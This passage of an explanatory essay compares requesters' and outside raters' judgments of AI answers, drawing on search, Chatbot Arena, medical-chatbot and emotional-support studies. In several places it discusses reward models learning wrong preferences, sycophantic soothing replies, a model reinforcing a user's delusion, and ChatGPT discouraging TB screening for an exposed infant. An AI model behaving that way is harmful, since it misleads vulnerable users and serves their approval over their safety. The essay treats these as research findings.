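*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) defines the searcher's own label as the right answer. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used about 2.5 million pairs of Bing search results in about ten languages. In each pair, the person who made the search had rated one result above the other, at or near the time they needed the information. Some searchers were members of the public, and others were Microsoft employees and contractors doing their normal work.

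The researchers then checked how often outside judges preferred the same result as the searcher. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate, Microsoft employees 24% and the AI model GPT-4 28%. Employees cost eight times as much as typical crowd workers, and GPT-4 a twentieth as much. These results show that outside raters vary widely in accuracy, and that training and close supervision probably help. Microsoft published only relative accuracy, so the figures don't show how often any group disagreed with the searchers.

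GPT-4's lead is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can stand in for requesters. The researchers used searchers' own labels to choose GPT-4's instructions, so its accuracy depended on having requester labels. More labels also can't fix some errors that raters share. In the researchers' example, raters who don't realize that a searcher wants to reach one particular website won't give a search engine credit for finding it.

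The paper also cites absolute figures from earlier work. Damessie and colleagues had people re-judge 120 documents from a TREC collection whose original assessors had written the topics. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.24 and 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for people in a controlled lab. Some of this disagreement comes from people's inconsistency with themselves rather than from being outsiders. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

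### Votes and ratings on assistant answers

Chatbot Arena is the nearest equivalent for AI assistants, because its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with the weaker Llama 2 13B, along with votes comparing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

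| Matchup | Visitors and first student | Visitors and second student | The two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Much of the agreement between visitors and students, which Chiang and colleagues call high, can be explained by how often both favored GPT-4 Turbo. It won about 76–81% of the comparisons by the visitors' votes and 83–89% by the students'. Two judges who favored it that often but otherwise chose at random would agree roughly 67–75% of the time, excluding ties. For visitors and the first student on the Llama matchup, the rate expected by chance is about 75%, slightly above the 72.8% observed. The visitors and that student may hardly have agreed at all about which of the weaker model's answers deserved to win.

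Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between visitors and students to visitors' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. They therefore treat the outside expert as right, while the Bing researchers treat the requester as right. On a factual question, the fact-checker's judgment is probably better. But the students did not know why a visitor had asked, so a visitor who needed a short answer and voted for the shorter one could have seemed mistaken to them. The percentages don't show how much of the gap came from visitors overlooking errors and how much from students not knowing the purpose of the question.

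Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, treated the requester's preference as correct but used AI models as the outside judges. They drew about 1,000 opening prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which paid participants rated answers to their own messages. They excluded refusals and, for the main test, pairs whose ratings differed by ten points or less. An AI judge that saw a short profile of the participant picked the answer the participant had rated higher 72.8% of the time. Without the profile, it did so 68.5% of the time, disagreeing with the participant in nearly a third of cases.

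Dong and colleagues also tested human outsiders, but on opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys instead of assistant answers. They gave 30 American annotators profiles of survey respondents, which included education, religion, income and political party, and had them predict which of two answers each respondent had chosen. Individual annotators were right 59.6% of the time, and the majority of three was right on 63.3% of 300 questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the annotators who formed the majority were confident, they were right 71.4% of the time, but that covered only 42 questions.

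An opinion question usually has no better answer, so predicting someone's choice depends on knowing the person. But when raters compare two assistant answers, one is often plainly worse, which makes an outside rater's job easier. The 63% figure therefore mainly indicates how little a demographic profile tells outsiders about someone's preferences when neither answer is clearly better. It is a poor estimate of how accurate preference labels are.

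In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended movies to another. The workers took the perspective of the person seeking a movie and rated 18 qualities, such as accuracy, satisfaction and rapport. The study has no ratings from the people who sought the movies, so it measures only how consistent outside raters are with one another.

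A single worker's ratings had a reliability between 0.12 and 0.30. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. It was highest for accuracy and satisfaction and lowest for humanness, which suggests that outsiders struggle most with judging the social side of a conversation. Averaging the ratings of about five workers raised reliability to between 0.41 and 0.69.

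These figures limit how closely outside ratings could match the seekers' own. If raters' individual errors are unrelated to the seeker's view, the correlation between their ratings and the seeker's cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. For satisfaction, the limit is 0.55 with one rater and 0.83 with about five. For humanness, it is 0.35 with one and 0.64 with about five. The actual correlation could be much lower, because raters might agree with each other but not with the seeker. Asking more detailed questions may not help much, since many of the workers' ratings rose and fell together, as if they reflected one overall impression.

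Most votes on question-and-answer websites come from readers rather than from the people who asked the questions. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. AI models told to write more popular answers added explicit reasoning, while the answers that readers voted up tended to be more emotional and vivid. Neither the votes nor the judgments of the study's 100 annotators came from askers as a group, so the study does not compare requesters with outside raters.

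On Stack Exchange, researchers can count how often the asker accepts the answer with the most votes. They would have to interpret the count carefully, because seeing which answer the asker accepted may influence readers' votes, and an asker may accept an answer before a better one arrives.

### From these figures to training data

None of these percentages can serve as a general error rate for preference labels. Raters of assistant answers usually have more information about the request than search raters do. Prompts in Chatbot Arena average about 95 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Chiang and colleagues, and longer messages reveal more about what their writers want. But a prompt's length doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains the fact that matters. The father could write three paragraphs about the fever without mentioning that his daughter was born prematurely.

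Stable rankings are reassuring for developers who use labels to choose between finished models, but less so for those who use labels in training. If 2% of requests resembled the father's, and outside raters chose the wrong answer to every one of them but agreed with the requesters on all the others, their labels would match the requesters' 98% of the time, and a ranking of models would rarely change. But a reward model trained on those labels could learn to recognize this kind of request and prefer the wrong answer almost every time.

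A developer needs disagreement rates for particular kinds of request, especially those where the better answer depends on private facts. Google's experiments probably understate disagreement on such requests, because Chouldechova and Mease discouraged raters from submitting highly personal or confidential searches.

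## Medical questions

A pediatrician could tell whether each answer to the father's question about his feverish daughter was medically sound, and the father probably couldn't. But only the father knows whether he can afford to miss work, what he fears most and how he understood the answer. Judging an answer well requires both kinds of knowledge, but most studies of medical chatbots have either collected them separately or not collected the patient's at all.

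### Clinicians judging replies to patients

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) relied only on clinicians' knowledge to judge the replies. The researchers took 195 questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals respond to medical questions, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three clinicians from a team of five judged each pair of replies without being told who wrote which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians', and rated its replies empathetic far more often.

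The five clinicians who rated the answers were also coauthors of the paper. The people who had posted the questions did not rate the answers, and Ayers and colleagues noted that patients might judge empathy differently.

One person had found a hard lump and asked whether to go to an emergency department, go to a walk-in clinic or make an appointment. The physician replied that it was not an emergency and that the person should take the first available appointment. The chatbot discussed possible causes and explained when each option might be reasonable. All three clinicians who compared the replies preferred the chatbot's. The person who asked might have agreed, or might have preferred the physician's direct answer.

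Another person had run into a metal bar and hurt their head. The clinicians rated the physician's information slightly higher on average (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's reply, which they had rated much more empathetic (4.67 against 2.33). Their preference labels therefore reflected both the quality of the information, which is the part clinicians are best qualified to judge, and how caring the reply seemed, which the patient can judge better.

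Length may explain some of the result, since the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The chatbot won 62.0% of evaluations against the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. Patients may share some of this preference for longer replies. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which used questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long. The AI replies scored 3.4 and the physicians' 2.4.

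*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample of laypeople, who also favored the chatbot. But they rated a reply as more empathetic if they believed a physician had written it, whoever the real author was. Someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot may therefore feel less cared for than a rater who doesn't know the author. Hiding the author is also difficult. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where physicians outperformed ChatGPT on questions about medication, evaluators recognized the chatbot's replies at least 98.6% of the time.

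### Criteria written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) splits the clinician's judgment into smaller parts. For this test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not do and carries between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually the AI model GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is then:

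score = points from all criteria met / total points available from positive criteria

Suppose a physician wrote three criteria for the fever question. An answer earns 8 points for listing the signs that a child needs a doctor and 6 for asking about her medical history, and it loses 7 for promising that the fever will pass. An answer that only lists the signs scores 8/14, or 57%. If it also asks about her history, it scores 100%. If it lists the signs but makes the promise, it scores 1/14, or 7%.

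*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to 3,474 of the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria it used were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

Unlike a rater choosing between two finished answers, a physician who notices that a question lacks an important fact can write a criterion that rewards asking for it, even if no existing answer does so. But the physician still has to guess which facts matter to the person asking. AI models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, so often no real person asked the question.

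*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale, and derives its own from clinical guidelines instead. That makes each criterion easier to check, but guidelines don't cover everything patients ask. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, had German patient organizations choose the 20 most important questions about each of four rheumatic diseases. Three of the diseases had current European guidelines, which left 40% to 55% of the questions unanswered. The worst gaps were in questions about family planning and the disease's effect on daily life, and for two of the diseases the guidelines answered none of these.

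HealthBench's physicians also disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of the physicians' judgments and found a split in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two judges. Physicians had separately marked which conversations were uncertain and why. The split rate was 28.0% where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Where the medicine was the only source of uncertainty, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

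The physicians may have disagreed because each filled the gaps with different assumptions. If so, disagreement between experts could help a developer find requests that need more information. Disagreement would be an imperfect guide, since these categories explained only about 3% of its variation. It also depends on experts noticing that something is missing. A pediatrician would probably wonder about the girl's medical history, but might not think of the ninety-minute drive.

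### Patients and clinicians on the same replies

Kremer and colleagues also had patients and rheumatologists rank the same answers, which came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google Search's AI Overview. For each disease, five patients who had it and five rheumatologists ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them. Patients ranked Gemini first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63%. Patients ranked AI Overview last 55% of the time and rheumatologists 57%.

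The two groups agreed with each other much more than the individuals within each group did. The reliability of a single rater was between 0.07 and 0.20 for patients and 0.11 for rheumatologists. As with search engines, different judges picked the same winner but often disagreed about particular answers. Private facts were also unlikely to matter much for these questions, because the organizations had chosen them to suit many patients.

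Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used 59 messages that patients had sent to their clinicians. Thirty volunteers from a research registry were more satisfied with AI replies than with the clinicians' replies (3.96 versus 3.05 out of 5). They were most satisfied with the AI replies about heart problems, whereas clinicians gave the highest ratings for quality and empathy to those about hormonal conditions. This is weak evidence that the groups disagree, because the volunteers' scores for heart problems (4.09) and hormonal conditions (4.00) differed by less than the standard error of either.

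Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the volunteers were not the patients who had sent the messages. This may matter most for the clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, compared with 1,471 for the AI's. A patient who has discussed a problem with a doctor for years may need only a two-sentence reply, but a stranger could find it curt.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 r/AskDocs posts. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies as the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm, while the laypeople gave all three models similarly good ratings.

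Laypeople found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. They put more trust in the Gemini replies that physicians rated as more accurate, which is more encouraging. With only 30 replies per model and lay raters averaging about 25 years old, either pattern could be specific to this sample. But if ChatGPT's pattern is common, training only on physicians' ratings could produce more thorough answers that fewer patients understood. A developer who used only laypeople's ratings might not learn which answers were safe.

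### Errors that patients miss

The case for expert raters is strongest when patients cannot see that an answer is wrong. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, collected 100 questions that patients had asked physicians on a German website. They had 64 patients and 15 specialists rate the website's replies and ChatGPT's. Both groups found ChatGPT's replies more useful and more empathetic.

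Three specialists in the relevant field checked each reply for potential harm, and 16 of ChatGPT's 100 replies were flagged by at least one specialist. The specialists rated the flagged replies lower than the rest for correctness (3.84 against 4.62 out of 5) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59). Patients rated the flagged replies as no less useful than the others. Most of the problems were too much or too little testing or treatment, or insufficient explanation. Spotting them took specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 centimeters are more likely to lead to cancer.

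The specialists did not agree about the danger either. For 15 of the 16 replies, only one of the three saw potential harm. Some of the drop in their ratings is unsurprising, because the specialist who flagged a reply also rated it. The patients, who had not asked these questions themselves, were asked whether the reply would have helped them, not whether it was safe. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer records something similar, so the result is still a fair warning about labels from people who rate answers to their own requests.

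Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors and by an AI model. Physicians had already sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. Collecting more labels from laypeople would not correct this error, because laypeople tend to make the same one.

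### Sound answers that don't help

A clinician's approval doesn't guarantee that an answer will help. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three AI models, and a control group used their usual sources.

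Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and choosing the right care less than 44.2% of the time.

The models had much of the necessary knowledge, but communication problems kept people from benefiting from much of it. They can leave out a symptom, misread a reply or fail to pick the important suggestion from a list. A physician reading the transcript might notice a missing symptom, but could only guess what the person had understood.

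The participants were acting out scenarios, and the models are now old. Newer ones may be better at getting the details they need from users. But the experiment shows why testing a model's medical knowledge is not enough, and why a rater would need to know what the requester understood or did next.

### The same advice for different people

Fasting is usually safe for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows such facts about the person asking. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask.

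The researchers also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 items, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded one another, such as a chronic illness, little money and nobody to help them.

The judge was o3, an AI model from OpenAI. It estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be and how well the answer guarded against it, then gave a safety score from 1 to 7. It scored each answer both with and without a client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Health answers scored about one point lower for clients of medium vulnerability than without a profile. For clients of low vulnerability, the answers were rated at least as safe as they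 were without a profile.

Real users might avoid this problem by describing their circumstances. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety, and the other used those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4 but remained about a point below the context-blind scores.

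The choice of facts made no significant difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, their top fives shared an average of 4.5 facts. People can apparently recognize the relevant facts in a list of 14, but a worried person typing a question might not think to include them. The researchers also caution that what people say they would disclose may differ from what they do disclose.

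### Real health conversations

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied a similar method to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored each one without a user profile, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as high-risk. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of the conversations were high-risk.

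For the context-aware scores, another AI model read each person's earlier conversations and listed lasting facts relevant to their health, such as chronic conditions, habits, family situation and finances. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 people, came after the person had revealed such a fact. Gemini scored these conversations again, this time with these facts included.

| Country | Conversations scored both ways | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
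|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

When the judge saw the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were now rated high-risk. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of those that had seemed high-risk were no longer rated that way, typically because the profile showed that the danger did not apply to that person. These rates don't describe health conversations in general, because the conversations scored both with and without a profile were riskier than average even without one.

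The largest increase was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle. Without profiles, 27.6% to 38.0% of them were high-risk, among the lowest rates of any topic. With profiles, 54.8% to 68.0% were. A rater can see that a question about chest pain is serious and may be careful with it, but a request for a workout plan doesn't look risky if the person mentioned their surgery in a different conversation.

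Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in most of the harmful cases they examined, the fact needed to avoid harm was already somewhere in the user's history. ChatGPT may not have had access to earlier conversations when it replied, so it did not necessarily ignore the fact. But a developer could often have given the fact to a rater, with some loss of privacy for the user.

### What an AI judge can establish

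An AI model did the judging in both experiments, so the results show how much a profile changes an AI's estimate of risk. They don't show that anyone came to harm, that a physician would have changed their rating by as much, or that the person would have preferred a different answer. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate their judge against experts, and they advise caution about the exact size of the effect.

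Roy Chowdhury and Garimella partly checked the judge's ratings. One of them read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile and found a specific problem in every one. This suggests that the warnings given without profiles were rarely baseless, but it doesn't test the additional warnings the judge gave with them.

The instructions also produced some of the change. The context-aware prompt let Gemini take a point off for a highly vulnerable user and add one for a user with strong resources. Losing one point turns a 4 into a 3, which makes the conversation high-risk. But between 12.5% and 14.9% of conversations lost three points or more, which this rule alone can't explain. Random variation between two scorings can't fully explain the change either, because it should raise about as many scores as it lowers, and about three times as many fell as rose.

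These results are also hard to apply to preference labels, because both experiments scored answers one at a time, while a preference label usually compares two. If a user's ulcer makes both answers two points more dangerous, a rater who learns about it will still choose the same one. The choice changes only if the fact counts against one answer more than the other, as the girl's premature birth does in the fever example. The share of preference labels that would flip could therefore be smaller or larger than the quarter of seemingly safe conversations that turned out to be high-risk.

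### Asking for someone else

Many people, like the father, ask a chatbot about someone who depends on them. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, about 11% of the health conversations women had in Nigeria concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The figures were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. In the three countries where the figures differed, most of the women who asked about a dependent were between 26 and 35.

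When a user asks about someone else's health, a profile of the user can leave out what matters. A mother's history may cover her own diabetes and her work but not her son's allergy. The profiles did include a category for family life, but a child's illness could appear there only if the parent had mentioned it. A context-aware judge told to consider whether an answer was safe for "this specific user" might also focus on the user rather than the patient.

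The requester's own label has a similar weakness. In one of the conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. A parent who hoped to avoid the test might well have rated that answer highly, and the infant had no say. Even relatives who try to choose what an adult patient would want often guess wrong. With a small child, the question is usually what will keep her safe, and a pediatrician's judgment on that deserves more weight than the parent's satisfaction. But the pediatrician still depends on the parent for nearly all information about the child.

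## Emotional support

A father who writes about his daughter's fever may be frightened, or he may be calm and want a quick check before bed. A sentence acknowledging fear could help him take in the advice if he is frightened, but it would only delay the list of warning signs if he is calm. To choose well between answers with and without that sentence, an outside rater has to guess what he feels and what would comfort him.

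### Recognizing what someone feels

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well outsiders recognize emotions in other people's writing. They had 123 social media users in the United States upload their own posts from the past year and mark every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labeled each of the 729 posts using the same list. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five AI models from 2023 and 2024 also labeled the posts.

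The researchers treated the author's labels as correct and scored everyone else with F1, which combines two measures. Suppose authors marked anger on ten posts, and outsiders saw anger in eight posts, including four of those ten. Precision is the share of the outsiders' labels that were right, 4/8 or 0.50. Recall is the share of the authors' labels that the outsiders found, 4/10 or 0.40. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

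In this example F1 is 0.44. A perfect match scores 1, and a rater can't score well by ticking every emotion, because that lowers precision. Li and colleagues averaged the results over all the emotions.

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People demographically similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People demographically different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
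| AI models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Outsiders missed most of the emotions that authors had marked, and most of the emotions they named were ones the authors hadn't marked. The AI models were wrong about as often when they named an emotion, but they found more of the authors' emotions. Some of that lead may come from the scoring, which combined labels by majority vote. The AI models generally agreed with one another more than people did, so the vote would have removed fewer of their labels.

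Demographic similarity helped only slightly, and telling the AI models about the author's demographics also made only a marginal difference. If a developer matched raters to requesters by age, gender and race, the raters would probably still miss most of these emotions.

Li and colleagues set a hard task, since an outsider who chose sadness where the author chose grief got no credit. But it was easier than a rater's job in one way, because authors marked what they thought the post expressed, and people can feel things they don't express. The posts were also written for an audience, and more than half included images. Someone asking an assistant for help may describe their feelings at length or, like the father, not mention them. The scores therefore give reason to doubt that raters know what a requester feels, but they don't show how often raters choose the wrong answer.

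### Readers of other people's experiences

A rater might recognize a comforting reply without being able to name the exact emotion. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 readers. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about happy experiences and five about painful ones. For each account, readers rated a GPT-4 reply and a human reply for compassion and chose the better one.

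In the first two experiments, the human replies came from laypeople whom the team had selected for their compassionate writing. In the other two, which had 305 readers, they came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In the third experiment, readers preferred the AI's replies to the volunteers' 74% of the time on average when they weren't told who had written each reply, and 62% of the time when they were. The AI's lead in compassion was larger in replies about painful experiences than in replies about happy ones.

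The crisis volunteers had trained for telephone calls, in which they can listen and ask questions, so a single written reply probably doesn't show them at their best. Nobody had sent these accounts hoping for comfort, so the readers' choices show which replies look compassionate to an observer. Ovsyannikova and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to people who receive support themselves.

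Even the "recipients" in a study may be closer to outside readers. In *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026), 431 participants read a scenario about verbal harassment and rated replies to it. The researchers had assigned the scenario, so participants had to imagine being the target. They rated GPT-4o higher than mental health professionals for understanding the situation and validating feelings.

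### People judging replies to their own experiences

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people about a difficult situation in their own lives. Each participant received a reply written by either Bing Chat or a person, with a label that sometimes named the wrong author. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard than the human replies did, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' account of the study, AI and human replies made recipients feel about equally heard when the labels were accurate.

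Labeling a reply as human also raises its ratings when AI writes every reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people and told some of them that a human had written the AI's reply. Participants found replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the human had used AI to write the reply.

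Labels showing who wrote a reply have a less consistent effect on outside readers. In Ovsyannikova's study, the AI's lead shrank when readers knew which replies it had written. But Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found no significant effect of the label when 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a breakup. They rated GPT-4's advice higher than human advice overall (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5), whoever they thought had written it.

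Much of the AI label's effect should cancel out when raters choose between two answers, because both come from an AI. The label could still matter if only one answer contains a sentence such as "I feel your pain", which a requester may find hollow if they know a machine wrote it.

When nobody knows who wrote the replies, both recipients and outside readers rate AI-written comfort above comfort written by human strangers, on average. As with search engines, agreement on the average doesn't imply agreement on particular replies, so a person in distress and an outsider might still choose differently between two AI-written replies.

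### Choosing a source and feeling better

People may choose to receive empathy from a human even though they rate an AI's replies higher. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports this pattern in four experiments. In one, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. The researchers then gave each participant one reply from each source they had chosen. Although participants knew who had written each reply, they rated the AI's about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

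Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but selection may partly explain it. Participants saw AI replies only for situations in which they had asked for an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated an AI reply when they wanted a human.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the partner people preferred from the partner they got. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text chat. One experiment used GPT-4o and another used Claude Opus 4.6. After exclusions, the two experiments included 944 people who had shared an experience.

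Among participants who had chosen AI, those who got it rated their partner as more empathetic than those who got a human did. Among participants who had wanted a human, those who got an AI did not rate their partner significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment than those who got a human did, though they were somewhat more satisfied. But an AI model's scores of the transcripts showed no difference in how much empathy the AI had shown to those who had chosen it and those who had wanted a human.

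Participants therefore rated replies of the same quality differently, depending on a preference that an outside rater wouldn't see in the transcript. The experiment can't show that getting their choice caused the difference, because participants sorted themselves into the two groups. Those who chose AI already considered it much less judgmental than a human, and may just like talking to AI.

The choice of source also depends on the kind of interaction people expect. In these two experiments, 63% to 70% of participants chose AI, compared with 42% of choices in Wenger's. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about a stranger's judgment in a live conversation than in a single exchange of messages.

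A high rating or a choice of source doesn't show that someone felt better later. Wenger's participants rated each reply after reading it, and Shi's gave their ratings right after the chat. Shi and colleagues leave the effects on well-being to future research. Advice to apologize to a friend might feel unpleasant that evening but help a great deal by the weekend, while a soothing reply might turn out to be sycophantic.

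*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical trial suggesting that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Such a trial is much better evidence of benefit than a rating, but it evaluates a whole course of conversations, so a developer who wanted preference labels would still not know which replies had helped.

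### The same kind of reply, many times

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied why people like AI-written comfort. They collected 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, along with 303 replies from three AI models and 290 from people with degrees in psychology or a related field. Outside readers rated the AI models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the human replies 3.71. The researchers then broke the replies down into ten "tactics", such as validating feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience.

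One template matched 83–90% of the AI replies but only 40% of the human ones. A reply following it might open with sympathy, then restate the person's problem and validate their feelings, and then give advice and information, with more restating and encouragement along the way. In a second study with 1,000 posts and newer models, the template matched 60–83% of the AI replies and 6% of popular Reddit comments.

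Two replies that match the template can still give quite different advice. The template also describes how models respond to one particular instruction, which in the first study was to write a single empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. But the human replies contained things that the AI replies rarely or never did. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit comments mentioned the writer's own experiences, which an AI couldn't honestly do. In the first, the AI models asked questions in at most 11% of their replies, though a question may be the best response to a message as short as the father's.

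Readers in the first study each rated only four to eight replies, from a mix of people and models. Someone who confides in an assistant every week reads far more. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations, but they did not test this.

If they are right, labels on single replies will overrate the template. Suppose a template reply is worth 4.2 to someone the first time and 0.05 less each time after that, while more varied replies are always worth 4.0. By the sixth conversation the varied reply is better, and over 20 conversations the template averages only 3.7. A rater who reads only one conversation will still pick the template every time. The reward model will learn the same preference, because its input doesn't include how many similar replies the person has already read.

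People may not tire of the template, however. In another study by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. (Participants could choose both.) Among participants assigned to discuss personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%.

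Repetition evidently did not drive most of these people away, although the figures leave out those who dropped out or rarely used the chatbot. Participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to prefer AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked confiding in AI may have given it more feelings to validate. But a well-liked reply might also make someone slightly less likely to call a friend. A rater comparing two replies cannot observe that effect, and the requester may not notice it either.

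### Crises

Developers can't reasonably ask someone who is suicidal to compare two replies, because one of them might do harm and the request would interrupt a conversation in which the person needs help. A user's condition may also impair their judgment of the replies. In an example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI's preferred reply is kind but says that this isn't possible. The user might well prefer a reply that agreed with them, so training on their preference could teach the assistant to reinforce the delusion.

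These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 40,000 messages, about the number of comparisons in Nvidia's dataset, would include about 20 such messages. A developer who wants enough labels to train or test a model has to look for these cases or create them.

OpenAI consulted clinicians, who judge what is good for the person rather than what they would choose. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. The clinicians' grades therefore probably reflect both their own training and OpenAI's policy.

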